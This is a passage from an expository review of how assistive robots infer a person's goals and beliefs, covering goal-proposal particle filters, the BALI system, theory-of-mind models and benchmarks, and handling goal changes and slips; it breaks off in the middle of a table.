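To help with the soup, and not just stay out of the way, a robot has to come up with soup as a possible goal. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* describes how people might do this when there are too many goals to consider one by one, and gives an algorithm based on the idea. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested it with a game in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and an observer guesses the word. Nine to eleven blocks can spell between about 150 and 800 English words. Inverse planning over all of them is possible but slow.

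Their algorithm instead starts from clues. When a person reaches a subgoal, it suggests complete goals that often include that subgoal. Boiled water suggests tea, and a stack that reads "ink" suggests "pink". In the word game, the suggestions come from a simple statistical model of which letters tend to go together. The algorithm is a particle filter, like the one in GAP, and keeps a small set of weighted guesses. After each action it does the following:

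1. It proposes N new goals that fit what the person has just built.
2. It simulates plans for each new goal and gives the goal a weight according to how well those plans explain all the actions so far.
3. It multiplies the weight of each older guess by the probability of the latest action under that guess.
4. It draws N guesses from the whole collection in proportion to their weights, and merges duplicates.

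The weight in step 2 is P(goal, plans, actions) ÷ Q(goal), where Q is the probability of proposing that goal. Dividing by Q keeps the program from favoring a goal just because it proposes that goal often. Suppose a boiled kettle leads the program to propose tea with probability 0.6 and soup with probability 0.1, while the prior times the likelihood is 0.06 for tea and 0.02 for soup. The program proposes tea six times as often, but each tea proposal gets a weight of 0.1 and each soup proposal gets 0.2. On average, tea's total weight is three times soup's, as Bayes' rule requires.

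The checking matters because clues can mislead. Suppose someone puts "i" on top of "n" and "k", and an observer thinks the word may be "pink". The person then puts "t" on top of the "p". The stack still suggests "pink", but someone spelling that word would have no reason to bury the letter she needs next. Inverse planning gives that action a low probability if the goal is "pink", so the observer soon drops the guess.

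Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the algorithm's guesses with those of 100 people across 16 scenarios. They measured similarity on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Similarity to people's guesses |
|---|---|
| Proposals with inverse planning | 0.33–0.36 |
| Exact inference over every possible word | 0.31 |
| Proposals alone | 0.30–0.32 |
| One half of the participants compared with the other | 0.44 |

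The combined method matched people most closely when it kept only two guesses, although the margins were small. It clearly beat proposals alone on scenarios like the "pink" one. It was about as accurate as exact inference and used a fraction of the computation. But the version that matched people best gave the true word an average probability of only about 0.15 to 0.18, whether it kept two guesses or fifty. Exact inference also had trouble, so much of the uncertainty came from the game. A few blocks rarely reveal a whole word, so an assistant would often have to act before knowing the goal.

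This openness is also limited. Participants knew that the answer was an English word of three to eight letters, and the program had statistics for such words. A kitchen robot would need similar knowledge about which subgoals go together, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest extracting from language models. The robot's designers would no longer have to list the possible goals, but they would still supply the source of proposals, and the robot could not recognise a goal that this source never produced.

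*IntentVLM* (2026) uses the same order for video of a person in a kitchen. A video-language model first generates candidates such as "make coffee" and "heat water for tea", then selects among them. The selection step is meant to reduce hallucinated intentions.

### BALI: goals from words and actions

GOOD proposes goals from what people say, and the word-game algorithm from what they do. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues combine the two in BALI (Bidirectional Action-Language Inference), described in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*. Their coauthor Scassellati worked on Cog at MIT.

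Suppose a person says she wants a sweet, healthy breakfast and then fetches oats and fruit. Her words rule out stew, and her actions suggest oatmeal or a parfait. BALI assumes that she and the robot take turns, and on each turn it does the following:

1. A language model summarises her preferences and actions in one sentence, including the likely dish, the current stage and sensible next steps. This keeps the robot from overreacting to one odd action.
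2. The model updates a list of plausible goals, adding new ones and removing those that no longer fit. It also scores each goal.
3. If the robot is uncertain enough, it asks a question and adds the answer to her stated preferences.
4. The robot builds a tree of possible future actions, alternating between itself and the person. A language model removes actions that don't suit the current goals.
5. The robot scores each branch of the tree, takes the first action of the best one, and starts again after the person's next move.

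The scores in the last step come from what the researchers call attractor fields. For each goal g, F_g(a) expresses how relevant action a is to that goal, and for each stated preference l, F_l(a) does the same. With open goals, another language model supplies these numbers. The total for an action is:

S(a) = Σ w_g × F_g(a) + Σ w_l × F_l(a)

Here w_g and w_l are weights that the researchers can adjust. A branch's score is the sum of S(a) over its actions. Fetching fruit scores well for both oatmeal and a parfait, so the robot can do something useful before it is clear which one she wants. The language model rates how well each goal fits, and nothing outside the model checks those ratings, whereas the proposals in the word game go through inverse planning.

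The question rule weighs the robot's uncertainty against the cost of interrupting. Uncertainty is the entropy of the goal probabilities:

H = −Σ p(g) × log p(g)

Entropy is zero if one goal is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, if n goals are equally probable. The cost of interrupting starts at C_max just after a question and falls steadily to C_min over a set period. The robot asks if:

H > C × log n

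The robot therefore asks when its uncertainty, as a share of the maximum, exceeds the current cost of asking. With probabilities of 0.77 for tea and 0.23 for coffee, that share is about 0.78. Suppose the cost falls from 1 to 0.4 over the six steps after a question. The robot stays quiet after one step, when the cost is 0.9, but asks after three, when it is 0.7.

The robot then picks the question it expects to reduce entropy most. If oatmeal, stew, smoothie and parfait are equally probable, "Warm or chilled?" rules out two of them whatever the answer, while "Do you want stew?" would usually rule out only one. BALI simplifies by treating all possible answers as equally probable, so it can overrate a question whose answer is nearly certain.

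### What working without a list costs

Ghose and colleagues tested BALI on 967 simulated cooking tasks. Each simulated person had two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast", and made a recipe that fitted both. The 30 recipes were kinds of pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothie and parfait, and averaged 22.7 steps. A mistake was a step that the recipe didn't need.

In the open version, the robot did not have the list of recipes:

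| Method, open goals | Mistakes per task | Top guess correct | True goal in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 13.1 | 56.4% | 87.3% |
| Large language model alone | 11.4 | 45.4% | 74.9% |
| Actions only | 11.8 | 49.8% | 87.3% |
| GOOD | 13.4 | 56.7% | 89.8% |
| BALI without questions | 4.9 | 57.5% | 98.1% |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.1 | 75.2% | 98.8% |
| BALI with questions, large model | 3.1 | 78.9% | 98.9% |

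When BALI asked no questions, its top guess was hardly better than GOOD's, yet BALI made about a third as many mistakes. Its advantage therefore came mostly from choosing actions well under uncertainty. It looked a few steps ahead and favoured actions that suited several plausible goals, while GOOD acted on its single best guess. GOOD was also at a disadvantage because it ignores what the person does. Roughly two questions per task made BALI's guesses much more accurate but prevented only one or two more mistakes.

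Ghose and colleagues also tested versions that had the list of 30 recipes. One of these also had a policy bank containing many ways of making each recipe. For that version, they trained a conventional classifier on 300,000 action sequences, 10,000 per recipe, to recognise the goal from the person's actions so far. The next table compares the versions that could ask questions.

| What the robot has | Language model | Mistakes per task | Top guess correct | Last wrong guess, as share of task |
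|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list | Small | 4.1 | 75.2% | 6–7% |
| No list | Large | 3.1 | 78.9% | 6–7% |
| List of recipes | Small | 1.6 | 64.0% | 41.7% |
| List and policy bank | Small | 0 | 95.0% | 9.3% |

The same small model made 4.1 mistakes without the list and 1.6 with it, and the policy bank removed the rest. This strongly supports using fixed lists where they are practical. A hospital kitchen with 30 standard meals could have a robot that recognises all of them, and its engineers would have little reason to accept four mistakes per meal. However, someone would have to produce the 300,000 sequences, and do it again when the menu changed. In a home, it is better to compare BALI's three or four mistakes with the mistake of a robot that serves tea to someone making soup.

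Even that comparison is easier for BALI than a home would be. The "open" goals came from the same 30 recipes as the closed ones, and language models are trained on plenty of text about oatmeal and pasta. The robot also had a fixed set of possible actions and ingredients. The test shows that a robot can manage without a written list of ordinary dishes, but it doesn't cover a family recipe that exists nowhere else, or someone who boils pasta to make a necklace. The simulated people never made errors or changed their minds. The 967 tasks are also less varied than their number suggests because they share 30 recipes, so the statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of the results.

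Some of the reported figures are also hard to reconcile. "Top guess correct" is the share of steps at which the robot's best guess was right. If its last wrong guess came 6–7% of the way through a task, it must have been right for at least 93% of the steps, but the reported accuracy is 75–79%. The figures for the version with a policy bank are consistent, since a last wrong guess at 9.3% fits an accuracy of 95.0%.

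Another odd result is that the robot guessed the goal more accurately without the list (75.2%) than with it (64.0%), yet made more mistakes. Looser scoring might explain this, because a free-text goal can match a recipe to varying degrees. GOOD also scored higher with open goals (56.7% against 49.1%), but BALI without questions scored lower, so the explanation is uncertain. The number of mistakes is the safer measure because it depends on what the robot did and changes in the expected direction as the robot gets more information.

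### From simulation to a robot arm

Ghose and colleagues also tried BALI in three trials with a real robot arm. The participants came from their research group but had not worked on the project. They used appliances without heat or blades and mock ingredients, with coloured beads in place of liquids. They said each action aloud, so the robot didn't have to recognise it from the camera.

One participant asked for "something quick" and began making a smoothie. The robot correctly guessed a fruit recipe but started blending before all the ingredients were in. Another asked for "something healthy" and began a salad. The vegetables could have gone into several dishes, so the robot asked whether she would use the pan or the bowl. She chose the bowl and the robot helped with the salad, although she marked it as a mistake when the robot poured oil. In both cases the robot inferred the general goal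 but got a detail wrong. This suggests a practical problem for open-ended inference, because a robot can infer that someone wants a salad and still not know whether she likes oil on it.

Each step took 12 to 14 seconds to compute, even with the small model, a powerful graphics card and a tree only two actions deep. A 23-step recipe would take about five minutes of computing. The policy bank reduces the need for language models, which is another reason to prepare common goals in advance and generate new ones only when those fail. Patel and Chernova found no earlier work in which a robot builds up its own set of goals, which it would have to do to avoid working out the same goal from scratch each time.

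A robot can also run the slow and fast parts of inference separately. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, do this for people who steer a robot arm with a joystick. Every so often, a language model proposes goals from a description of the scene and a record of the goals the person has completed or rejected. If she has just opened the oven, it might add "put food in the oven". Between these updates, a particle filter compares her joystick movements with the movements that would serve each goal, and adjusts the probabilities in real time. The robot then blends its own motion with hers:

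movement = α × robot's motion + (1 − α) × person's motion

If her movements fit none of the proposed goals, the robot returns full control to her. This serves as a kind of "something else" option with a safe default, and the robot can still propose a better goal at the next update. In a study with 12 participants, people spent less time steering and were more satisfied with this method than with existing ones. The language model also wrote the code for the robot's movements, and people had to correct small errors in those movements.

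The joystick makes the problem easier because a person who disagrees with the robot pushes the other way, and the robot detects this immediately. Someone who is chopping onions rather than steering the robot gives no such signal when it fills the kettle behind her.

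## How the robot can know what its partner is aware of

A robot that fills the kettle behind a woman chopping onions has to work out whether she knows the kettle has been filled. The hand-written systems handle this case differently. Devin and Alami's robot would record that she missed it, because the robot was outside her field of view. Favier and colleagues' planner would record that she knows, because she was in the same place as the robot. Either could be wrong, since she may have heard the water running or been wearing headphones.

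Both systems use a version of the rule that a partner knows about something if they are present and looking. The rule needs no training data and is often right, but it fails in several ways, some of which make the robot overestimate what its partner knows and others underestimate it.

### How the "present and looking" rule fails

| What happens | Example | What the robot wrongly records | Result |
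|---|---|---|---|
| She looks without noticing | She faces the clean table while thinking about her phone call | She knows the table is clean | Talks too little |
| She notices without understanding | She sees the robot tip something into the pot but doesn't realise it is salt | She knows the water is salted | Talks too little |
| She forgets | An hour ago she saw the robot put the cups in a cupboard | She still knows where the cups are | Talks too little |
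| She works it out from clues | From the hall, she hears the brush on the table | She thinks the table is unswept | Talks too much |
| She draws the wrong conclusion from clues | She sees the brush on a chair and assumes the sweeping is done | She knows the table is unswept | Talks too little |
| The sensors miss a glance | She looks over her shoulder at the table | She hasn't seen the table | Talks too much |
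| The sensors report a glance that never happened | She is looking at her phone, in front of the table | She has seen the table | Talks too little |

When this rule is wrong, the robot usually talks too little, because it overestimates how much people notice, understand and remember. As with Devin's robot, these errors are also harder to discover than those where the robot talks too much.

Researchers who study awareness test for noticing and understanding separately. In *Will You Be Aware?* (2025), participants performed CPR in augmented reality while watching for incidents around them. The researchers rated a participant's awareness of an incident as good only if she had perceived it, understood it and made a sensible decision that matched her behaviour. The headset recorded her gaze 60 times a second, but these data can show only that she had the chance to perceive the incident.

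The robot also has to know where she is looking. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) points out that errors in estimating or calibrating gaze can shift the calculated gaze point away from what a driver is attending to. In a kitchen, a small shift from the pot to the salt beside it would make the robot think she had seen the salt and missed the pot, when the opposite was true.

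A robot on the far side of a room has even less information about where its partner is looking. Kolb and colleagues consider head direction unreliable at that distance, so their robot estimates gaze from the direction of the hips and shoulders. If someone at the sink glanced back at the table without turning their body, the robot would infer that they had not seen the table.

### Following someone through a house

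Kolb and colleagues tested this method in a simulated home. A person leaves a tidy house, and her children throw a party and move most of the objects. When she comes back, the robot follows her through the rooms. It keeps one map of the objects for itself and another for her. Whenever it sees her, it estimates her route since the last sighting and updates her map with everything that would have been in view.

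The robot's estimate of its partner's map placed objects, on average, about 0.36 metres from their positions in her actual map. Giving the robot perfect information about objects and poses made almost no difference, so its perception software was not the main source of error. Faults in the simulator accounted for more than a third of the error.

However, the simulated person noticed everything in her view. The test also left out clues from context, and the robot kept both maps indefinitely, which assumes that people never forget. The result shows that a robot can work out what was in front of someone as she walked around, but not how often a real parent would notice that the corkscrew had moved.

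The robot then had to choose which of her mistaken beliefs to mention. For each of nine activities, such as washing the dishes, a language model was prompted to pick the relevant objects from those she was wrong about. When prompted with the whole list at once, it found 86% of the relevant objects, but 44% of its picks were irrelevant, so the robot would talk too much. When prompted with one object at a time, only 23% of its picks were irrelevant, but it found just 41% of the relevant objects, so the robot would talk too little.

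Kolb and colleagues recommend the second prompt because they expect people to prefer getting fewer reminders over getting wrong ones. They didn't test this, and the preference probably depends on the stakes. A person might forgive several needless reminders if another one warned her about a hot pan.

### What a probability adds

A robot that estimates the probability that its partner knows something can take the stakes into account. Let p be that probability, a the cost of telling her something she already knows, and h the cost of leaving her ignorant. The expected cost is p × a if the robot speaks and (1 − p) × h if it stays silent, so it should speak if:

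p < h ÷ (a + h)

If not knowing something would harm the partner four times as much as a needless remark, the robot should speak unless the probability p that she already knows it is at least 0.8. Under the "present and looking" rule, p is always 0 or 1, so the relative harm never affects the decision.

Suppose a person who glances at the clean table has a 0.7 chance of noticing that it is clean. After one glance p is 0.7, and the robot should tell her. After two independent glances p is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.91, and it should stay silent. Then she reaches for the brush. In the earlier example, someone who wanted a clean table picked up the brush with probability 0.5 if she thought it was unswept and 0.05 if she knew it was clean. Bayes' rule gives:

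p = (0.91 × 0.05) ÷ (0.91 × 0.05 + 0.09 × 0.5) ≈ 0.50

The robot should now speak after all. A robot with a strict line-of-sight rule would have been certain from the first glance that she knew, so her reaching for the brush could not have changed its estimate.

Kolb and colleagues suggest replacing "seen" with a confidence value of this kind, based on the viewing angle or on how long the object was in view. The right numbers are hard to find. The 0.7 here is invented, and the two glances are unlikely to be independent if she is preoccupied throughout.

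### A toy that moves while someone is away

*Bayesian Theory of Mind for False Belief Understanding in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi, 2023) gave a robot a probabilistic model of what a person believes. It adapted Baker and colleagues' joint inference of beliefs and desires to a task from a study of 18-month-old infants. In this task, a "searcher" puts a toy in one box, and a "tricker" moves it to another, either while the searcher is out of the room or while she is there. The searcher then goes to the first box.

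If the partner missed the switch, she is probably looking for the toy, and the robot should point to the other box. If she saw it, she presumably doesn't want the toy, and the robot should acknowledge that. Her last action is the same in both cases, so the robot must keep track of what she knows to interpret it.

For each place y where the toy could be, the model keeps b(y), the probability that the searcher gives to that place. It updates this at each step:

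b_t(y_t) ∝ P(o_t | x_t, y_t) × P(x_t, y_t | x_(t−1), y_(t−1), a_(t−1)) × b_(t−1)(y_(t−1))

Here x is her position, o is what she observes and a is her action. The first factor measures how well a place fits what she can see from her position. The second allows for movement by her or the toy, and the third is her previous belief. While she is out of the room, her observations fit every place equally well, so they can't correct her belief. The model jointly infers her belief and her interest in the toy from the whole sequence of events.

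Hellou and colleagues simulated 500 sequences of eight visits each to the boxes and varied how often the searcher missed the switch. The share of false beliefs that the model inferred closely followed the true share. This doesn't prove that the model was right about each visit, but a model that ignored the events could not have followed the share from 0% to 100%. The model judged the searcher's interest in the toy less accurately when it also had to judge it away from the boxes. When she was interested half the time, it inferred interest less than 40% of the time.

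They then tried the model on a Pepper robot with two actors, a red ball and two marked boxes. Pepper gave the expected response both when the searcher left and when she stayed. But the most important input to its probabilistic calculation was whether she had seen the switch, and Pepper decided that with a version of the old rule, by counting the people in view. A searcher who stayed in the room reading her phone would have counted as a witness.

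### Does it help people to hear about the change?

*Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025) extended the model, calling it hierarchical Bayesian theory of mind, and tested it with users. The robot learns to collect and deliver each toy as separate sub-tasks, which is easier than solving one large POMDP, and earns more reward for going first to the toy its partner prefers. It learned over 10,000 simulated episodes, with the toys swapped half the time. During the task, it estimates what the person wants and where they think the toys are from their instructions and what they can see.

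In an online study, 110 participants looked at a virtual room containing a teddy bear and a ball. Fog then hid the room and the toys changed places. The robot asked which side to start with, so participants chose while holding a false belief. Each participant met one of four robots:

| What the robot took into account | What it said at the first toy |
|---|---|
| The participant's beliefs and wishes | Someone has moved the toys; should it pick this one up or go to the other place? |
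| Beliefs only | Someone has swapped the toys |
| Wishes only | It is picking up the object the participant suggested |
| Neither | It is picking up the object |

Participants rated how well they understood the robot, how well they could predict it and how closely its behaviour matched their expectations. Angelopoulos and colleagues combined these ratings into a transparency score. Both robots that mentioned the swap scored significantly higher than both robots that didn't. They were also rated significantly higher on how much they had helped participants understand the changes in the room (p ≈ 0.001 or less), and the study used this rating as its evidence on false beliefs. The robot that also considered wishes didn't differ significantly from the beliefs-only robot on either measure.

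The effect on trust was less clear. The beliefs-only robot earned significantly more trust than the robot that considered neither, but the full system didn't. The paper reports the same t value with three different p values for transparency, so at least two of those figures are wrong. The overall pattern is still credible, because it also appears in the ratings of whether the robot behaved as expected.

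These results are good evidence that people like to hear about a change they missed, but weaker evidence for the model, because the researchers scripted the explanations and the fog ensured that everyone missed the swap. A robot with a simple rule to announce any unexpected toy could have said the same thing. The study also didn't ask participants afterwards where they thought each toy was, which would have measured their false beliefs directly.

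A simulated test of the model is more informative about awareness. A user asks for the ball, and the robot finds the bear instead and explains the swap. If the user then sends the robot to the other place, the model infers that the user knows about the swap. If the user tells the robot to pick up the toy in front of it, the model still treats the false belief as likely until the user sees the robot carrying the bear. Devin's robot assumes that anyone who hears a message has understood it, whereas this model uses the person's reply to check. The model can still be wrong, because the user may have understood and decided that either toy would do.

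### Learning to read the scene

Rules and Bayesian models both need a program that turns camera images into facts such as "she was there for the switch". A vision-language model can work directly from the video, which might show a puzzled look or a second search of the same drawer.

*MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that tests whether such models can use what they see to help someone. It has 590 examples from two home simulators, 390 about correcting a false belief and 200 about an unstated goal. In one example, Alice puts an apple on the table and leaves, David moves it to the fridge, and Alice comes back and walks around. The model has to describe the scene, state its own beliefs and Alice's, and list the robot's actions, such as opening the fridge and bringing her the apple. In another, the power fails while someone is reading, and the robot has to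 work out that she is looking for candles.

In some examples the camera doesn't show where an object went, and the right response is to tell the person that the object has moved. Favier and colleagues' planner can't represent this situation because it assumes the robot always knows the true state of the world.

The next table gives two of the scores, both out of 100. The belief score measures how closely the model's written beliefs resemble the annotators'. The action score is the share of the annotators' actions that the model also listed.

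| Who answered | Beliefs | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Nine trained people | 61.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on MindPower | 46.5 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4o | 39.5 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8 | 2.5 |

The action measure is strict, and people scored only 26.3 on it, because there is usually more than one good way to help. Some models scored zero because they wrote commands such as "scan", which the simulators can't carry out. The trained model's training included similar examples in the same format, so part of its lead may come from learning what an answer should look like. The two scores use different scales, but GPT-4o came much closer to people in describing beliefs than in choosing actions.

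### Knowing when to stay silent

A model tested on MindPower sees the whole video before it answers, but a robot at home has to decide when to act. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, tests this decision. The robot watches events as they happen and should act only if a false belief or an unstated goal is hindering someone. If Alice wrongly thinks the apple is on the table but doesn't want it, the robot should do nothing.

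| System | Acted in time when someone needed help | Stayed silent when nobody did | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.59% | 99.51% | 3.80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 86.61% | 2.25% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.05% | 94.27% | 0% |
| MindClaw | 35.71% | 99.90% | 14.36% |

The ordinary models did far too little. One of them, OneThinker, never acted, so it got a perfect score for silence. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed a few tasks without ever acting in time, so some tasks may have been completed without the robot's help.

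MindClaw, the researchers' own system, keeps a table of where each object is and where each person thinks it is, much like the separate stores in the Toulouse robots. At each step, a dispatcher decides whether to update the table, reason about someone's beliefs, act or do nothing. It uses fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. Without the table, MindClaw completed no tasks. Replacing GPT-5.5 with the much smaller Qwen3-4B in the dispatcher lowered its accuracy only from 89.71% to 88.76%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the table and the fixed rules. Even so, MindClaw missed nearly two-thirds of the occasions when someone needed help.

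### Knowing what someone sees without using it

A robot can fail to help even when it has worked out what its partner knows. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, using a task from psychology. The model sees three blocks on a table. A partition hides the largest from a "director" on the other side, who asks for the largest block to go to the right. The director must mean the medium block, which is the largest one the director can see.

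The researchers gave 12 such scenes to nine models: Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.5 Plus. The models correctly answered which blocks the director could see 71.3% of the time, but which block to move only 12.0% of the time. On 77.8% of trials they chose the hidden block. Gemini 3.0 Pro chose the correct block in all 12 scenes, Opus 4.7 in one, and the other seven models in none.

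Seven of the models also did a version of the task without the partition, and all seven chose correctly in all 12 scenes, so poor visual perception doesn't explain the failures. Adults make this mistake too, though less often. In a related study, adults reached for the hidden object 24% of the time and young children 52%.

The models answered without reasoning first. When they had to state what the director could see before choosing, accuracy rose to 59.3%. GPT-5.5 went from 0 to 10 correct answers out of 12, although GPT-5.4 stayed at 0. This step is easy to build into a robot. The Toulouse robot that worked out which video tape a man meant used rules to do much the same thing.

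The same study also showed the models short animations in which triangles seem to coax or mock each other. All nine models attributed less intention to the triangles than adults typically do, averaging 2.31 out of 5 compared with 4.3 for adults. Doing well on one task didn't predict doing well on the other, so a single theory-of-mind score is weak evidence of how a model would behave in a kitchen.

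*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tested a longer interaction. One virtual agent knows which of two boxes holds a reward and has to guide or mislead a second agent through its movements, gaze, facial expressions and words. The second agent has ten rounds to work out where to go. Yan and colleagues ran 200 trials with each of 11 open vision-language models.

Most of the models didn't give clear signals, and when one did, its partner didn't respond. InternVL3.5-14B, for example, moved and looked towards the reward fairly consistently when it was helping, but the other agent's choices were almost unrelated to these cues. Only PCM-LLM, a hybrid from the same research group with a hand-built theory-of-mind module, both gave clear signals and responded to them. Training two of the models to copy PCM-LLM's individual actions made them worse at cooperating.

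The comparison favors PCM-LLM because its designers also designed the test. None of the 11 models had more than 15 billion parameters, and no people took part, so the study provides little evidence about the best systems. The director task provides stronger evidence because it included leading models from six companies, and Gemini 3.0 Pro got a perfect score on it. Stronger models than any in these studies have since come out, so the results are more useful for deciding what engineers should check than for judging what current models can do.

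### What each side gives up

A hand-written rule gives an exact answer about what the robot's partner is aware of, but only by assuming that she notices, understands and remembers everything in view. Engineers can predict when the robot will speak and find the cause when it speaks but shouldn't have, but they have to ignore most of the evidence about whether she took something in. A learned model can use that evidence, but its estimate of her beliefs may be correct and still have no effect on what the robot does. This failure is harder to detect because the model can describe her beliefs quite well when asked.

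An explicit record of what each person knows can help a robot track what its partner is aware of, and a learned model can help fill in that record. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in a program that stores what each character saw, heard or did and uses GPT-4o to help judge what this evidence supports. When someone moved an object without a character knowing, these records raised accuracy about that character's belief from 22% to 99%. Accuracy about the object's real location was 100% with or without the records, so the errors without them came from failing to track who was unaware of the move.

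Their program also distinguishes a cupboard that someone has found empty from one they haven't opened, which Favier and colleagues' planner couldn't do. But the accuracy test used written records of events from 50 scenarios, and those records already included who had access to what. A robot in a kitchen would have to work that out from its sensors.

To estimate what its partner is aware of, a robot needs to know how often people notice what is in front of them. Kolb and colleagues found no dataset on what people are aware of in a typical home or workplace. One established way to collect such data is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, in which researchers pause a task and ask people what they know about their surroundings. If they did this with people returning to a half-cleaned kitchen, engineers could replace an invented probability of noticing, such as 0.7, with a measured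 one, and learned models could train on what people believed. However, the questions might prompt people to look around more carefully than usual.

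## When the partner changes goals, errs or differs from the model

Most of the methods so far assume the partner has one goal, pursues it sensibly and behaves much like the real or simulated people the researchers had in mind. But someone in a kitchen may boil water for tea and then decide on coffee, salt the wrong pot, or cook competently in a way that nobody modelled. In each case the robot detects only an action it didn't predict, but the right response differs.

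### When she changes her mind

Bayes' rule in its usual form assumes the goal is fixed. After watching someone make tea for a while, a robot that uses it therefore needs a lot of contrary evidence to detect that she has stopped.

Suppose the robot gives tea a probability of 0.99 and coffee 0.01 when its partner switches to coffee. Because the two drinks share many steps, each later action might be only three times as likely if she is making coffee as if she is making tea. The odds of tea start at 99 to 1 and fall by a factor of three with each action, to 33, 11, 3.7, 1.2 and 0.4. Coffee becomes the more probable goal only after the fifth action. If the robot had started with a probability of 0.9999 for tea, it would need nine actions.

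One remedy is to assume that she has a small probability s of switching at each step. Before each update, the robot moves some probability between the goals:

P(coffee before the action) = (1 − s) × P(coffee) + s × P(tea)

If s is 0.05, the probability of coffee rises from 0.01 to 0.059 before she does anything, and that figure becomes the prior for Bayes' rule.

| Actions since she switched | P(coffee), fixed goal | P(coffee), s = 0.05 |
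|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

The robot now favours coffee after three actions. It would need only three even if it had previously given tea a probability of 0.9999, because tea can never start an update above 0.95. But the robot also gives up correct beliefs more easily. If she still wanted tea and had merely done two odd things, it would give coffee a probability of 0.42 instead of 0.08.

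Even with a probability that its partner has switched goals, a robot still has to work out which of its partner's earlier actions matter. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mason and a robot who are laying bricks when it starts to rain. The mason goes indoors to put up drywall, and the site is too noisy for him to tell the robot. The water the robot has already fetched is still useful for rinsing tools, but more mortar would not be.

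Like one version of BALI, their method uses a list of goals and a policy bank of action sequences that reach them. The robot and the person take turns, and the robot does the following:

1. It tracks up to three subsets of her past actions, each of which could serve a single goal, and adds every new action to all of them.
2. If no subset fits any sequence in the bank, it concludes that she has changed her goal.
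3. It then looks for past actions worth keeping. It discards the least general ones first, meaning those that appear in the fewest sequences, until the rest could all belong to one goal.
4. It plans a few steps ahead from each of the new subsets and chooses an action that would help with many of the remaining goals.

The last step also helps the robot find out what she wants. Each action in this task can be done only once, so if the robot does the jobs that are useful for many dishes, she is left with the ones specific to hers.

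In a trial with a real robot, one of the researchers began a berry smoothie and then switched to a fruit parfait. The blender, which a parfait doesn't need, was already running when the researcher put yogurt in a glass. Yogurt for a smoothie goes in the blender, so the robot detected the change and began helping with the parfait. The main comparison method, Recursive Bayesian, allows for switching but uses only a short history of actions, and it didn't settle on the parfait until the final step.

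Ghose and colleagues also simulated all 870 ordered pairs of 30 recipes. The simulated person kept to one recipe, switched once, or switched once and had a 10% chance of a mistake at each step. If she never switched, both methods made their last wrong guess about halfway through. If she switched, the new method made its last wrong guess earlier than the other method and wasted fewer steps, even when she also made mistakes.

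The comparison doesn't show how much of the new method's advantage came from detecting the change. The method also used a longer history of her actions and chose its own actions to draw out her goal, while Recursive Bayesian only processed observations. A switching probability combined with a longer memory might perform nearly as well. The new method can't detect a switch until she does something incompatible with her old recipe, which could take a while if she changes from one salad to another.

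### When she makes a mistake

A single slip by the partner can look like a change of goal. When the partner does something unexpected, Devin's robot replans for the same goal, in effect treating every unexpected action as a slip.

A robot could weigh the two explanations instead. Suppose there is a 5% chance that she has just switched goals, and someone who has switched would take the observed action with probability 0.2. Multiplying these gives 0.01. If she hasn't switched, suppose she has a 10% chance of a slip, which could be any of 20 equally likely actions. That gives 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.005, so the probability of a switch is about 0.68. A second action that fits the new goal equally well raises that probability to about 0.99. It may be worth waiting for one more action before abandoning the old goal, unless the robot's next step would be hard to undo.

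Bad planning is harder to recognise than a slip, because a person may take several sensible-looking steps towards a dead end. Someone who uses the last eggs in the icing can no longer bake the cake she clearly wanted. Ramírez and Geffner's formula would rule out the cake because no plan that includes her actions still reaches it, so the robot would stop considering that goal just when she needed more eggs.

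*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* describes a way to avoid this. Its model assumes that people plan only a little way ahead. A simulated person explores a limited number of possible situations, heads for the most promising one she has found, and plans again when she gets there. The number she explores is random, and so is the search:

P(explore situation s) ∝ exp(−f(s, g) ÷ γ)

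Here f(s, g) is the cost of reaching s plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance to goal g, and γ controls how random the search is. Because the randomness is in her planning and not in each action, a few actions that follow one plan are strong evidence for its goal. The robot uses a particle filter in which each guess contains a goal and a partial plan. To save computation, it extends a plan only when she has reached its end or departed from it.

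In one test, an agent in a maze wants one of three gems behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, without realising that it needed to collect two other keys first, and can no longer reach the gem. The program inferring the agent's goal rules out the red gem when the agent walks past that gem's door, and infers that the goal is the blue gem when the agent unlocks the wrong door. The mistake is good evidence about the goal because an agent that wanted another gem would have had little reason to make it.

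Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the program's estimates with those of eight people on ten paths through the maze, six of them inefficient or failed. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a standard method that assumes people choose each action with some random noise. On a path where the agent turned back for a second key, the standard method kept favouring the wrong gem because it assumes that noise will fairly often make an agent undo its own actions.

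The next table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the actions. The last column shows results for a version of the standard method that was given all the paths in advance, information no robot could have.

| Task and number of goals | Limited planning | Standard method | Standard method, paths known |
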